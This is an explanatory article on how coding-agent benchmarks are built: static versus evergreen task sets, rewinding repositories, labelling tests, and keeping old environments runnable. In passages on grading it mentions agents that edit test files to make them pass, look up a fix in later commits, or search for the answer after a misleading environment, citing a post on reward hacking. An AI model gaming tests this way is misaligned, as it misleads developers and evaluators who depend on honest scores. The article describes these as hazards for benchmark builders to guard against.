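# Static and evergreen benchmarks for coding agents, and the use of repository rewinding in offline evaluation

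## What is a coding-agent benchmark, and what makes one static or evergreen?

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Someone gives it a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and it explores and changes an existing program. A coding-agent benchmark is a set of such requests with a way to check the results, and the main score is usually the share of requests the agent resolves. Companies use these scores to choose a model or to decide whether a new version of their own agent is ready, and AI developers use them to report progress.

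Most of the requests are for bug fixes or features that developers have already completed. The people building the benchmark return the code to its state just before that change, which is called *rewinding*. They then give the agent the original request and run tests on what it produces. A benchmark is *static* if its list of tasks stays fixed, and *evergreen* if its builders keep adding or replacing tasks as developers write new code.

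### Repositories, commits and tests

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which is a folder of files together with a record of its earlier versions. Most use a program called Git to keep this record, and GitHub is the best-known website for sharing repositories. Each time a developer saves a set of changes to the record, Git stores a commit, which is a snapshot of the project's files with an author, a date, a unique identifier and a link to the commit before it. These links form the project's history, and programmers can restore the files to any point in it with a single command, which is called "checking out" a commit. A branch is a named line of commits. Developers usually try out a change on their own branch so that the main branch, which everyone else builds on, keeps working.

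A GitHub issue is a post on the project's page that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposal to bring the commits on one branch into another, usually the main one. It shows which lines the author wants to add and remove, a set of edits known as a patch or diff. Other developers comment on it, and if they approve, one of them merges it. Pull requests often link to the issue they resolve. This link makes GitHub useful to benchmark builders because it pairs a request in English with the code that satisfied it.

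An automated test is a short program that runs one piece of the project and compares the result with the expected one. It passes or fails without human judgement. Tests need a particular version of the programming language, particular libraries, and sometimes a database. A container packages all of this into an isolated environment that starts in the same state on any machine. Docker is the usual tool for this, and a Docker image is the stored package from which a container starts.

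### The three parts of a task

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, 2026), a talk about the cloud company Nebius's monthly benchmark, divides a task into a description, an environment and a verifier. The description is the title and text of a GitHub issue. The environment is a Docker image, typically one to ten gigabytes, with the project and its dependencies installed. The verifier is a set of tests from the pull request that resolved the issue.

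For example, suppose a small library has a function that calculates how many pages a list of search results needs. It divides the number of results by the number per page, drops the remainder and adds one. For 25 results at 10 a page, this correctly gives 3. For 20 results it also gives 3, so the last page is empty. A user opens an issue about the empty page. A developer changes the function to divide and round up, adds a test for the 20-result case and merges the pull request.

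To make a task of this, the builders start from the *base commit*, the version of the code just before the fix. The agent gets that code and the text of the issue. It does not get the developer's change, which is the *reference patch* (many papers call it the gold patch). The new test for 20 results is a *fail-to-pass test*, since it fails on the base commit and passes once the reference patch is in. The library already had a test for 25 results, which passes both before and after. That makes it a *pass-to-pass test*, and its purpose is to catch a fix that breaks something else. A careless agent might simply delete the step that adds one:

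| Test | Base commit | Reference patch | Careless patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 results, 10 a page, expects 2 (fail-to-pass) | 3, fails | 2, passes | 2, passes |
| 25 results, 10 a page, expects 3 (pass-to-pass) | 3, passes | 3, passes | 2, fails |

The careless patch cures the reported bug and breaks the ordinary case, so the task counts as unresolved.

The agent's patch only has to pass the tests, not resemble the reference patch. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, ran six agent configurations on 2,487 public tasks and found that the successful patches of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, were larger than the reference on one benchmark and smaller on another. They define "resolved" as meaning only that the benchmark accepts the run. A maintainer might still reject the patch, and Badertdinov has seen passing patches that leave temporary files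 behind. A correct patch can also fail. Developers often write the tests after the fix, so a test may require the exact wording of an error message when different wording would also be correct.

A score also depends on the software used with the model. "Harness" can mean either of two pieces of this software, and sources do not always specify which. The agent harness surrounds the model, supplies its tools and controls what information carries over from step to step; Shayanfar and colleagues call it the scaffold. The test harness prepares each task, launches the agent and records the result. The agent harness can shift a score noticeably. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, tested agents on the company's code. When they gave a basic agent harness notes that developers had written about the codebase, its solve rate rose by 6.4 percentage points. The same notes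 did not help a better-equipped agent harness.

### Offline and online evaluation

*Offline evaluation* means running an agent on recorded tasks, away from live users. GitHub uses the term for the tests it runs on AI models before making any change to its production environment. *Online evaluation* measures an agent while people are using it. Its standard form is the A/B test, in which a company gives some users the current agent and others a candidate replacement, then compares results such as how much of the agent's code each group keeps.

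The great advantage of online evaluation is that real users make the requests and judge the answers, but it is slow. Jha and colleagues say an A/B test takes weeks to reach statistical significance and requires considerable engineering effort. If the candidate turns out to be worse, real users will have been working with it during the test. A company can avoid this risk with a shadow deployment, where the candidate runs alongside the live system and nobody sees its output. But these runs are hard to repeat because the code and the surrounding services change from one run to the next.

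An offline test puts no user at risk and lets a team try ten variants of an agent on the same tasks from the same starting state. But running the test costs money. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lists average costs per task on the current version of its own benchmark, from $0.03 for the cheapest model setting to $17.28 for the most expensive. At those rates, running a hundred tasks once would cost between $3 and about $1,700.

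A repeatable benchmark can still produce different scores from run to run. The starting state and the tests stay the same, but a model makes different choices each time. Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each on 132 tasks. The top three finished within roughly one percentage point of each other, with overlapping ranges, which Jha and colleagues treat as a tie. Badertdinov and the Nebius team run every task five times because of this variation.

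The more serious weakness of offline evaluation is that the recorded tasks may not resemble the work people bring to an agent. People write GitHub issues for other developers, but when typing to an assistant they tend to be brief and to assume that it knows the context. Companies with enough users therefore evaluate agents both online and offline, and Cursor describes its own process as a hybrid of the two. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a coding model that Cursor trained, uses "online" differently. Its passage headed "Online Evaluations" is about scoring the model at intervals during its training. Those tests involve no users, so they are offline in the terms used here.

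### What stays fixed and what changes

A static benchmark fixes its tasks, their environments and their tests at release. The best-known examples are SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks drawn from the issues and pull requests of 12 Python repositories, and SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers screened for quality. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, describes the main hazard of this design, training contamination. The issues and their fixes are on public websites, and newer models train on text from those websites, so a model is more likely to have already seen the answers as the benchmark ages. OpenAI cited evidence of contamination when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

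An evergreen benchmark draws its tasks from a range of dates, called the task window. Its builders move or extend that window as time passes, so the task list is never final. At least three quite different designs fit this description.

The most familiar evergreen design is a stream of new tasks from many public repositories. Each month the SWE-rebench team collects problems from the month before and runs about thirty models on them, all with the same simple agent harness. By June 2026 the collection held 860 Python tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). SWE-bench-Live (2025) began in May 2025 with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, and a month later it had 1,565 tasks from 164. Readers need to know whether a score covers all the tasks or only the newest batch, since only the newest batch is likely to postdate a recent model's training. Because the tasks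 are public, outsiders can inspect and rerun them, but each batch can also enter the training data of later models once it is published.

CursorBench is a private benchmark that Cursor reissues in numbered versions. Its tasks come from the company's own engineers' sessions with the agent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the median task as 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, and the median request as only 390 characters, compared with 1,185 or more in the public sets. One task asks the agent to find out why a process reports failure after its second and third attempts succeeded, and the server logs contain unrelated warnings. Privacy keeps the tasks out of other companies' training data, so Cursor issues new versions mainly because agents improve and users start asking for harder things. According to Cursor's changelog, version 3.0 covered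 editing, restructuring and bug fixing. Version 3.1 added planning and code review, 3.2 added instruction following and advanced tool use, and 4.0 added much longer problems. The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check the tasks, which Cursor uses to rank its own models.

In the third design, the builders repeatedly reconstruct the task set against one live codebase, as Jha and colleagues did at Meta with a benchmark called Harvest. Meta keeps its code in a monorepo, a large repository that many teams share, and the tools for searching and building that code work only on its latest version. The team therefore keeps the current code and undoes a single past change in it, which is called *backing out* the change. The agent then receives the prompt that a Meta developer originally typed to the company's assistant. As developers continue to edit the same files, more of the old changes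 can no longer be backed out cleanly, and the benchmark loses those tasks. Harvest would therefore need new tasks even if no model ever trained on its contents.

"Evergreen" is not a settled term for these benchmarks. SWE-bench-Live uses "live", Nebius' *SWE-rebench* announcement uses "continuously updated", Jha and colleagues write "rolling" and Jiang and colleagues write "dynamic". Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* proposes another term, for sets of purpose-built tasks that maintainers correct and extend in versions, as with software. In research on question answering, "evergreen" means nearly the opposite. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), for example, uses "evergreen" for questions whose answers do not change and "mutable" for those whose answers do.

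### Rewinding and freshness are separate choices

Because the best-known static benchmark rewinds its repositories, it is tempting to treat rewinding as part of what makes a benchmark static. It isn't. Rewinding settles the state of the code from which the agent starts, and freshness settles how long a task stays on the list. All four combinations exist:

| | Static: the list stays fixed | Evergreen: the list keeps changing |
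|---|---|---|
| **Rewound** | SWE-bench Verified: the code as it stood before a known fix | SWE-rebench: the same method, applied to new fixes every month |
| **Not rewound** | FeatureBench: working code with a feature cut out | Harvest: today's code with one past change backed out |

FeatureBench is perhaps the least obviously static of the four. According to Shayanfar and colleagues, its builders pick some tests, delete the source lines those tests exercise (at least 100 lines) and ask the agent to write the missing feature. The starting point doesn't have to be an earlier commit, but the task list is as fixed as that of SWE-bench Verified.

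Separating the two choices helps diagnose a suspicious score. If an agent finds the fix inside the repository it was given, the fault is in how the builders prepared the starting state, and a new task can have this fault as easily as an old one. If the model remembers the fix from its training, preparing the starting state more carefully won't help, and the builders need a newer or private task.

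Changing a benchmark's tasks keeps them new to models, which learn a fixed set over time, but it also makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the third version of CursorBench in March 2026, and its successor, Composer 2.5, scores 27.7% on version 4.0. Cursor had put in harder tasks, so the two scores alone cannot show whether its models got better or worse. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend static sets for comparing methods under a stable protocol and dynamic ones for judging the latest models. A benchmark can also include both. *FutureBench* (2026), a renewable benchmark of questions about recent events, recommends rerunning one fixed group of questions at every release, testing a new group beside it and reporting the two results separately.

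## How does rewinding a repository turn a past change into a repeatable test?

A merged pull request contains most of what a coding-agent task needs: a starting point, a working solution and often some tests. Benchmark builders have to separate these pieces because the project's current code includes both the solution and its tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for doing this, which later benchmarks have mostly kept while changing individual steps.

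### Choosing the change

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and edited a test file. They identified the issues by searching titles, descriptions and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407 candidates. Running the tests and checking the results cut these to 2,294, about one in forty of the original pull requests. The request given to the agent comes from the text of the issue and excludes comments posted after the developer's first commit, since they might describe the fix.

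These conditions favor small tasks, because a change merged together with its tests often fixes a small, isolated bug. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) partly attributes the benchmark's many small tasks to this filter. It reports that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, and that annotators thought an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten of the tasks within an hour.

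In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe an internal benchmark built from the data company's own code. They picked recent, human-written pull requests that touched only a few modules and had good tests. They wrote each request from the pull request's description instead of relying on issues. They kept the goal and any constraints but removed explanations of why the fix was right, because these would have made the task too easy.

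### Finding the base commit

Suppose a shop's software has a function that converts a typed price into cents. It turns "12.50" into 1250, but it stops with an error at "1,200.00" because it can't read the comma. A customer opens an issue. A developer starts a branch and, three commits later, has a fix that deletes commas before reading the number. Colleagues have merged two other changes into the main branch in the meantime:

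```
main branch   A --- B --- C --- D --- S --- E
                     \
fix branch            f1 --- f2 --- f3

B   the developer starts the fix branch
C   a colleague makes the function accept negative prices, for refunds
D   a colleague corrects the help text
S   the fix joins the main branch
E   later work
```

The commits f1 to f3 don't appear on the main branch because this team uses squash merges, which combine all of a pull request's commits into one new commit. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) examined 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each and found at least one squash merge in 39% of them, up from 18% in 2016. Squashing is mostly convenient for a benchmark builder because S holds the whole fix, but a script that searches the main branch for the pull request's original commits won't find them.

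The longer a branch stays open, the more the main branch changes. The builder now has two possible starting points, B and D. The base commit that GitHub reports is the state of the main branch when the developer opened the pull request, which is B if the developer opened it straight away. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing with Coding Agents* that comparing this commit with the merged result attributes to the pull request everything that other developers merged in between.

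In the shop example, the refund test fails at B, where the function still rejects negative prices, and passes at S. A builder who compared B with S would therefore conclude that the refund test belongs to the comma fix. An agent that handled commas perfectly would then fail for not adding refunds, which were not part of its task.

Milanese and colleagues needed the exact size of 114,134 Java pull requests, so they worked out the last commit before each merge from the way the team had merged it:

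| Merge method | What appears on the main branch | Where the code just before the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | A new commit that joins the two branches | Its first parent, the previous commit on main |
| Squash merge | One new commit with the combined edits | Its parent |
| Rebase merge | Rewritten copies of the pull request's N commits | N commits before the last copy |
| Fast-forward | The branch's own commits, unchanged | The first earlier commit that isn't part of the pull request |

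By this rule the shop's base commit is D. Starting from B can also work if the builder takes the reference patch from the fix branch (f1 to f3) and ignores what happened on main. Jimenez and colleagues do this, using the base commit recorded for the pull request and the pull request's own edits. They also keep a copy of each project with its full history, in case its owners later rewrite that history and the base commit disappears.

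A task's starting and ending commits can also be much further apart. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, reduced each project's main branch to a single line of commits and chose pairs of commits that were on average 71 commits and 233 days apart. They ran the later version's tests on the earlier code. The failing tests determined what the agents had to build, over as many as 20 rounds of work.

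### Splitting the edits and building the environment

Commit S changes the price function and adds a test for "1,200.00". The builder has to separate the two kinds of edit because the grader needs to run the new test on code that lacks the fix. Jimenez and colleagues put edits to any file with a word like "test" or "testing" in its path into a test patch, and all other edits into the reference patch.

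SWE-bench then runs only the test files that the pull request edited. Brand and Denain point out that an agent's patch can therefore break something covered by another test file and still count as a success. Gaba and colleagues at Databricks instead run every test that depends on a file the original pull request touched. They identify these tests using the company's build system, which records which tests depend on which files.

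A new test may also call a function that the developer created as part of the fix, and no agent could guess its name from the issue. Jimenez and colleagues therefore discard a task if its tests, when run without the fix, fail because a name is missing. This filter doesn't catch the other ways tests can reject correct work.

The old code also needs a suitable environment. Jimenez and colleagues set one up by hand for each release of a project. They had first considered one per task, which took too much manual work, and one per project, which didn't suit the older versions. SWE-bench moved its evaluation fully into Docker containers in June 2024.

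In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use an agent to set up the environment. The agent starts in a bare Ubuntu container, checks out the commit before the change and installs missing dependencies until the project's existing tests run. The team then turns the commands that worked into a recipe for rebuilding the same environment. Some old dependencies are no longer available, which can rule a task out.

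Storing complete Docker images for all of SWE-bench's thousands of tasks takes about 2,000 gigabytes. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes images with three layers, with general language tools at the bottom, one project's dependencies in the middle and the individual task on top. Many tasks share the lower two layers, and storing only those takes about 100 gigabytes.

### Labelling the tests

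With the environment ready, the builders find out what each test can detect. In SWE-bench the sequence is:

1. Check out the base commit and install the project.
2. Apply the test patch, which adds the new tests but not the fix.
3. Run the tests and record which pass.
4. Apply the reference patch.
5. Run the same tests again.

Comparing steps 3 and 5 identifies the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. SWE-bench ignores tests that fail after the reference patch, and it discards the task if no test changed from failing to passing. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most of the tests check for damage to existing behaviour.

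This comparison assumes that only the reference patch changed between the two runs. Suppose the shop also has a test that fetches an exchange rate from a website. If the website is down in step 3 and back up in step 5, the comma fix appears to have repaired that test. Jha and colleagues had this problem at Meta, where temporary faults in the test machines made unrelated tests fail on the old code. They now run each test three times on the code without the fix and treat the first two runs as a warm-up. They count a test as fail-to-pass only if it fails on the third run and its log contains no sign of a machine fault.

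Other teams check whether repeated runs agree. *SWE-bench++* (2025) creates each environment three times, runs the tests on the reference patch three times in separate containers, and keeps a task only if every result matches. Chen, Meng and colleagues run the relevant tests five times. For one of their four task types, building the environments and removing unstable cases reduced about 3,000 candidate pull requests to about 800.

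Repeated runs catch the most unreliable tests but miss some of the others. A test that fails at random once in twenty runs still has a 77% chance of passing five times in a row. It would then enter the benchmark as a sound pass-to-pass test and occasionally fail an agent whose code was correct.

### Running the agent and scoring its patch

In 2023, this stage usually didn't involve an agent. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and a selection of files and had it write a patch in one attempt. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Because the grader only needs a patch, researchers could later use the same tasks to test agents that explore the code and run commands for an hour.

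Chen, Meng and colleagues keep the agent's working area separate from the grading. They extract the agent's changes and apply them in a fresh container, so a package it installed or a file it left behind can't affect the result. Then they restore every test file to its original state, in case the agent edited one to make it pass. The original SWE-bench procedure applied the test patch first and the model's patch second, which left more room for interference. Builders also need to remove later commits from the agent's copy of the repository, or the agent may look up the fix.

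In the shop example, Agent 1 deletes commas and spaces before reading the price. Agent 2 throws away everything except the digits and reads what remains as a number of cents:

| Test | Before the fix | After the reference patch | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1,200.00" gives 120000 (fail-to-pass) | error, fails | 120000, passes | 120000, passes | 120000, passes |
| "12.50" gives 1250 (pass-to-pass) | 1250, passes | 1250, passes | 1250, passes | 1250, passes |
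| "-3.00" gives -300 (pass-to-pass) | -300, passes | -300, passes | -300, passes | 300, fails |
| Task resolved? | no | yes | yes | no |

Agent 2 has fixed the reported bug but also turned every refund into a charge. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved". It scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing, because a task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. If a patch doesn't apply to the code, the grader tries once to repair its formatting and gives it a zero if it still doesn't apply. The grader also counts a test missing from the results as a failure.

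Agent 2's patch also reads "7" as seven cents instead of seven dollars. The table doesn't show this fault because the shop has no test for whole-dollar prices. If nobody had written the refund test either, the task would count as resolved.

The builders can test the grader the same way they test an agent. SWE-bench's software can submit the reference patches as if a model had written them, and all of them should succeed. For its own benchmark, the health company Fullscript also requires that an empty patch fail.

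### What a repeatable starting point makes possible

In ordinary development, someone fixes a bug once, so nobody learns how another agent would have handled it. After rewinding the repository, a team can repeat the task with one component changed and the others kept the same, and see what difference the change makes. Grading the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, takes only about 30 minutes on a 16-core machine, according to the benchmark's documentation.

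Fullscript used this approach to settle arguments among its engineers about which coding setup to use. Its benchmark has 36 tasks from the repository of a service that interprets patients' lab results. Of these, 23 ask for code, and the other 13 cover code review, questions about the repository and design planning. The company made three main comparisons, running each setup once:

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Tasks resolved |
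|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Code as the agent harness | Sonnet 4.6: 22 of 36; Opus 4.8: 21; Haiku 4.5: 16 |
| Skills (packs of extra instructions and tools) | Each model in turn, with the same harness | Opus 4.8: 15 of 23 with none, 17 with the best pack |
| Agent harness | Sonnet as the model | Claude Code: 18 of 36; pi, a minimal harness: 22 |

Fullscript also ran the models with all skills turned off, so that it could include models from other companies on equal terms. Opus then came first with 26 tasks, ahead of Sonnet with 24 and the open-weight model GLM-5 with 20.

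Sonnet in Claude Code resolved 22, 24 and 18 of the same 36 tasks in three rounds with somewhat different settings, so pi's four-task advantage over Claude Code looks unreliable. The two harnesses had the same outcome on 30 tasks, so pi must have resolved five of the other six and Claude Code one. Two equally good harnesses would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The gains from skills are even smaller, at most two tasks. Fullscript describes the benchmark as a proof of concept and plans to run each task several times before it trusts any ranking.

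The differences in cost are easier to believe. At the same prices, the 36 tasks cost $22.66 with pi and $35.28 with Claude Code, though pi took about 6 minutes 40 seconds per task and Claude Code about 4 minutes. Similarly, when Gaba and colleagues at Databricks ran the same model in two harnesses, quality stayed the same but the cost per task sometimes more than doubled, mainly because one harness sent the model about three times as much text at each step.

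Databricks also found that a model's listed price can be misleading. Opus 4.8 costs about 1.7 times as much per token (a short piece of text, the unit by which companies charge) as Sonnet 5. But Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens on Databricks' tasks, so it cost $2.09 per task compared with $1.94 for Opus. It also completed fewer of the tasks, 81% compared with 87%. Databricks could only discover this by giving both models the same work.

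Using its own repository also let Fullscript decide what counts as a bad failure. Besides a pass-or-fail result, each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100 for how much of an engineer's work it would save. A patch that edits the right file and passes half the hidden tests earns partial credit, but one that breaks a clinical safety rule gets zero, even if it passes every test.

### Why the surrounding code has to be old too

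A builder could avoid much of this work by removing one function from today's repository and asking a model to write it again. Several earlier code generation benchmarks used the latest version of each project in this way. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much using the latest version changes the scores.

The team took 400 functions, half in Python and half in Java, from pull requests that had added them to well-known projects. Seven models had to write each function from a description. A search program cut the repository into snippets and gave the model those that shared the most words with the description. In one condition it searched the repository as it stood just before the developers added the function, and in the other it searched the latest version. The team ran everything three times and averaged the results.

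Every model did better with the latest code. GPT-4 wrote 34.5% of the Python functions correctly with it and 26.5% with the code from the proper date. In Java, its scores were 20.5% and 14.5%. Across all the models and several ways of selecting snippets, rewinding the repository lowered scores by 10.0% to 61.1% relative to the scores with the latest code. GPT-4's eight-point drop in Python is a 23.2% decrease by this measure.

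In an example from Django, a framework for building websites, later code helped a model write a function that the developers had added in January 2019. The search program found a similar function in the latest version and passed it to the model, which then wrote a correct answer. The similar function dated from September 2022, so no developer could have consulted it when writing the original.

Later versions can also be misleading, because developers delete code as well as add it. When they wrote another Django function in January 2015, the repository contained a close match that would have been a good guide, but someone later removed it. A search of the latest version found nothing useful, and the model failed.

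The net scores don't show how often the two effects work in opposite directions. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 20 Java tasks only with the latest code and 10 others only with the old code, so the outcome changed on 30 tasks but the net difference was 10. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since the models' answers varied from run to run. For GPT-4 in Python, all 15 changes favoured the latest code.

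The distortion grew as Zheng and colleagues moved the repository forward one release at a time. It was also larger for functions that relied on code outside their own class. Rewinding reduced success on these functions by an average of 30.9%, compared with 14.0% for functions that relied only on code within their class. This fits the explanation that the models were using later code, because the first group depends most on the rest of the repository.

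The exact percentages probably don't apply to current coding agents. The models in the experiment were much weaker, could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time and couldn't explore the repository. An agent that can search every file has more chances to find helpful later code, but it may need the help less. The problem is most relevant to benchmarks like Meta's that back out a change instead of rewinding the repository, because the agent can see code that developers wrote after the change it is trying to reproduce.

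## What has to be restored besides the source code, and what if it cannot be?

Checking out an old commit restores the files in the repository. A program also needs libraries, a compiler, an operating system and sometimes a website, and these keep changing after the commit. Code that once worked can therefore fail today even though nobody has edited it. In a benchmark's results, a test that fails for this reason looks the same as one that fails because of the agent.

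### What an old program depends on

Packages, the ready-made libraries that a project downloads, cause much of the trouble. A project lists the packages it needs, often with a loose requirement such as "version 2 or later". Suppose the shop's software lists a currency library this way, and in 2021 the installer fetched version 2.1. Today it fetches version 4.0, which has a new name for one function, so the shop's old code stops with an error. Many projects avoid this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, but a lockfile only helps while those versions are still available.

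Specifying an exact package version doesn't help if it is the wrong version. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin and colleagues, 2026) lists the repairs that the AI company Poolside made to four public benchmarks before testing its own models on them. One SWE-bench Verified task specified version 68 of setuptools, a Python packaging tool. That version produced a deprecation warning, which made the grader fail the task, so Poolside switched to version 58. Nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, needed repairs because their packages had changed since the tasks were written.

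Programming languages change too. Java 11 dropped a standard component for reading XML files, so older programs that rely on it won't compile unless someone adds it back or installs an earlier version of Java. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of tasks in 20 languages, uses separate base images with Java 11, 17 and 21 to suit projects of different ages.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below all of this, and containers use the kernel of whatever machine they run on. One test in Tokio, a library for network programs, passes only if a connection closing at a particular moment produces an error. The kernel in Poolside's test machines didn't report the closure that way, so the test failed every time, even on code that no agent had changed.

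Some tests also contact websites. A test in the documentation tool Sphinx uses a page on w3.org that now refuses the request. Eight tasks from Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, rely on a public testing site that sometimes returns errors under heavy load. Poolside now answers those requests with a local substitute and uses the public site only as a fallback.

Many teams cut off network access during evaluation so that agents can't look up the fix, but this breaks any test that needs a website. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Others among the 16 specify packages that don't work with the project's old code. Similarly, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the missing tasks and used all 500.

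These exclusions probably make little difference to scores. GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks, and the largest possible effect on any model is 3.2 points. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16 on that leaderboard, so most are solvable in a working environment.

The system clock is easy to forget. Badertdinov recalls that several SWE-rebench images once started with a default date in the 1970s, which broke tests that depended on the time. (Many computers count time from January 1, 1970, so an unset clock shows a date around then.) Today's date can also cause failures, because the security certificates stored with some old tests have expired. Setting the clock back to the date of the commit would make those certificates valid again, but connections to today's websites could then fail because the sites' certificates would not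 be valid yet.

Failures are harder to notice than these when everything runs but part of the environment is too new. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for handling structured data. The image contained jq's old source code, but it was built after the bug was fixed and also included a ready-to-run copy of jq. The agent ran that copy, couldn't reproduce the bug and inferred that it had already been fixed. It then started searching for the fix instead of working one out.

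### How often old code still builds

*Revisiting the building of past snapshots* (Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) measured this decay by repeating a 2014 experiment in which other researchers tried to build every past version of 100 Java projects. In 2020, Maes-Bermejo's team could recover the complete set of commits for only 79 of the projects, even with a public archive of source code. These 79 projects had 101,811 commits with instructions for the same build tool. Of those commits, 22,737 built successfully in 2014, but only 14,664 did in 2020.

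Of the commits that built in 2014, 63.7% still built six years later. Packages and other files that the build could no longer download caused 59% of the new failures, and compilation errors caused none. But decay can't explain every failure, because more than three quarters of the commits had already failed to build in 2014.

Older code compiles even less often. *Compilation of Commit Changes within Java Source Code Repositories* (2024) tried to compile versions of Java projects from around the time of known security fixes, some dating back to 2005. Fewer than 15% compiled with the projects' own build scripts.

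A benchmark also needs the tests to pass. Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and Gortázar (2024), in *Testing the past*, ran the tests in old versions of 86 Java projects. On average, every test passed in only 52.5% of the versions whose tests could be built. Usually only a few tests failed, since the average was 94% on a measure that counts individual tests. A benchmark builder can leave those few out when labelling. A test that works at labelling and breaks a year later is a greater danger, because a single broken pass-to-pass test makes the task impossible to resolve.

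All of these researchers used automatic attempts with little or no repair, so their figures understate what benchmark builders can achieve. Builders can choose the projects that work and repair some of the rest, as Chen and colleagues do with their setup agent.

### What a saved container image fixes

Once an old program runs, the builder can save its environment by keeping either the Dockerfile, which names a starting image and the packages to install, or the finished image, which contains the installed files. Each rebuild from the Dockerfile downloads the packages again, so the resulting environment can differ from the original, or the build can fail.

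In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reran 5,298 Dockerfiles less than two years after they had worked in 2023, and 72% still produced an image. Of the 1,096 new images whose packages could be compared with those in the originals, only 70 had exactly the same versions. In half of those 1,096 images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

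Well-written recipes seem to last somewhat longer. Of 121 recipes for Docker's official images, 88% still worked. But following the usual advice, such as specifying exact package versions, explained very little of why some recipes worked and others failed. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile, whether or not it had ever worked, and built an image from only 56% of them.

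A saved image keeps the same versions of the packages, compiler and system libraries because nothing has to be reinstalled. It doesn't include the kernel, the current time or any website the tests contact, and it normally runs on only one type of processor. It also preserves any mistakes made when it was built, such as installing a version of jq that is too new.

Someone also has to keep storing the image. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that developers uploaded in 2023 and found that 2,079 were no longer accessible. Most of the missing images were probably routine ones that their owners had no reason to keep. A benchmark's maintainers have more reason to keep theirs, but they may have to pay to store hundreds or thousands of gigabytes for as long as anyone wants to repeat the test.

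### Installing packages as of a past date

If nobody saved an image at the time, a builder can tell the installer to ignore anything published after a chosen date, usually the date of the base commit. The Python installer uv and the JavaScript installer npm both have a setting for this. In the shop example, with a 2021 cutoff, the installer again chooses version 2.1 for "version 2 or later". Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, keeps dated archives of its packages, and installing from a 2019 archive is one way to avoid a version of jq that is too new.

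A date cutoff can't restore a package that its owner has deleted. It also selects the newest version available on that date, while the project's developers may have been using an older one. Each installer covers only its own packages, so a cutoff for Python libraries doesn't affect the compiler or system libraries.

Nix, a package manager, offers a more complete solution. It identifies every component of an environment, including the compiler, by a code calculated from its exact contents and build instructions. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann used Nix to rebuild packages from 2017. Of the 14,461 that had built originally, 14,452 (99.94%) built again. Three of the nine failures occurred because a build script rejected the newer kernel or operating system, and another involved an expired certificate.

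This success depended on Nix's public store, which still held the old source code and prebuilt packages that each build needed. Most projects also don't describe their environments in Nix, so a benchmark builder would have to write those descriptions.

### Meta's "time travel" problem

These remedies only work if a project and its tools fit inside an image. At Meta they don't. The company's programmers and agents rely on shared services that Jha and colleagues could not take back to an earlier date. They call this the "time travel" problem, and it has several causes:

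- Code search and file navigation run on remote servers that continually index the latest code and keep only a limited record of the past. An agent working on last year's code might learn from them that a function is in a file that didn't exist then.
- Compilers and command-line tools expire automatically after 30 to 365 days.
- The build system and the programs that check code for errors use indexes of the whole repository, which expire within days or weeks. Today's tools may be unable to recreate them for old code.
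- Meta keeps the logs of its automatic tests only briefly, so an agent can't consult the failure report that the developer was looking at.
- Security rules may forbid running outdated code near live services.

Backing out changes from today's code keeps these tools working. The team could have given agents the old code without them, but the results would then have been a poor measure of how the agents perform at Meta.

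### How backing out works and why it stops working

In the shop example, the fix added a line that deletes commas from the price. To undo the fix, the version-control program applies the edit in reverse, removing that line from today's code. Support for refunds and everything the team has written since remain in place.

Now suppose another developer has changed the line so that it deletes spaces too. The program looks for the original line, can't find it and reports a conflict. A person could work out what to remove, but the team at Meta drops the task. Even without a conflict, removing the change can break newer code that calls a function the change introduced.

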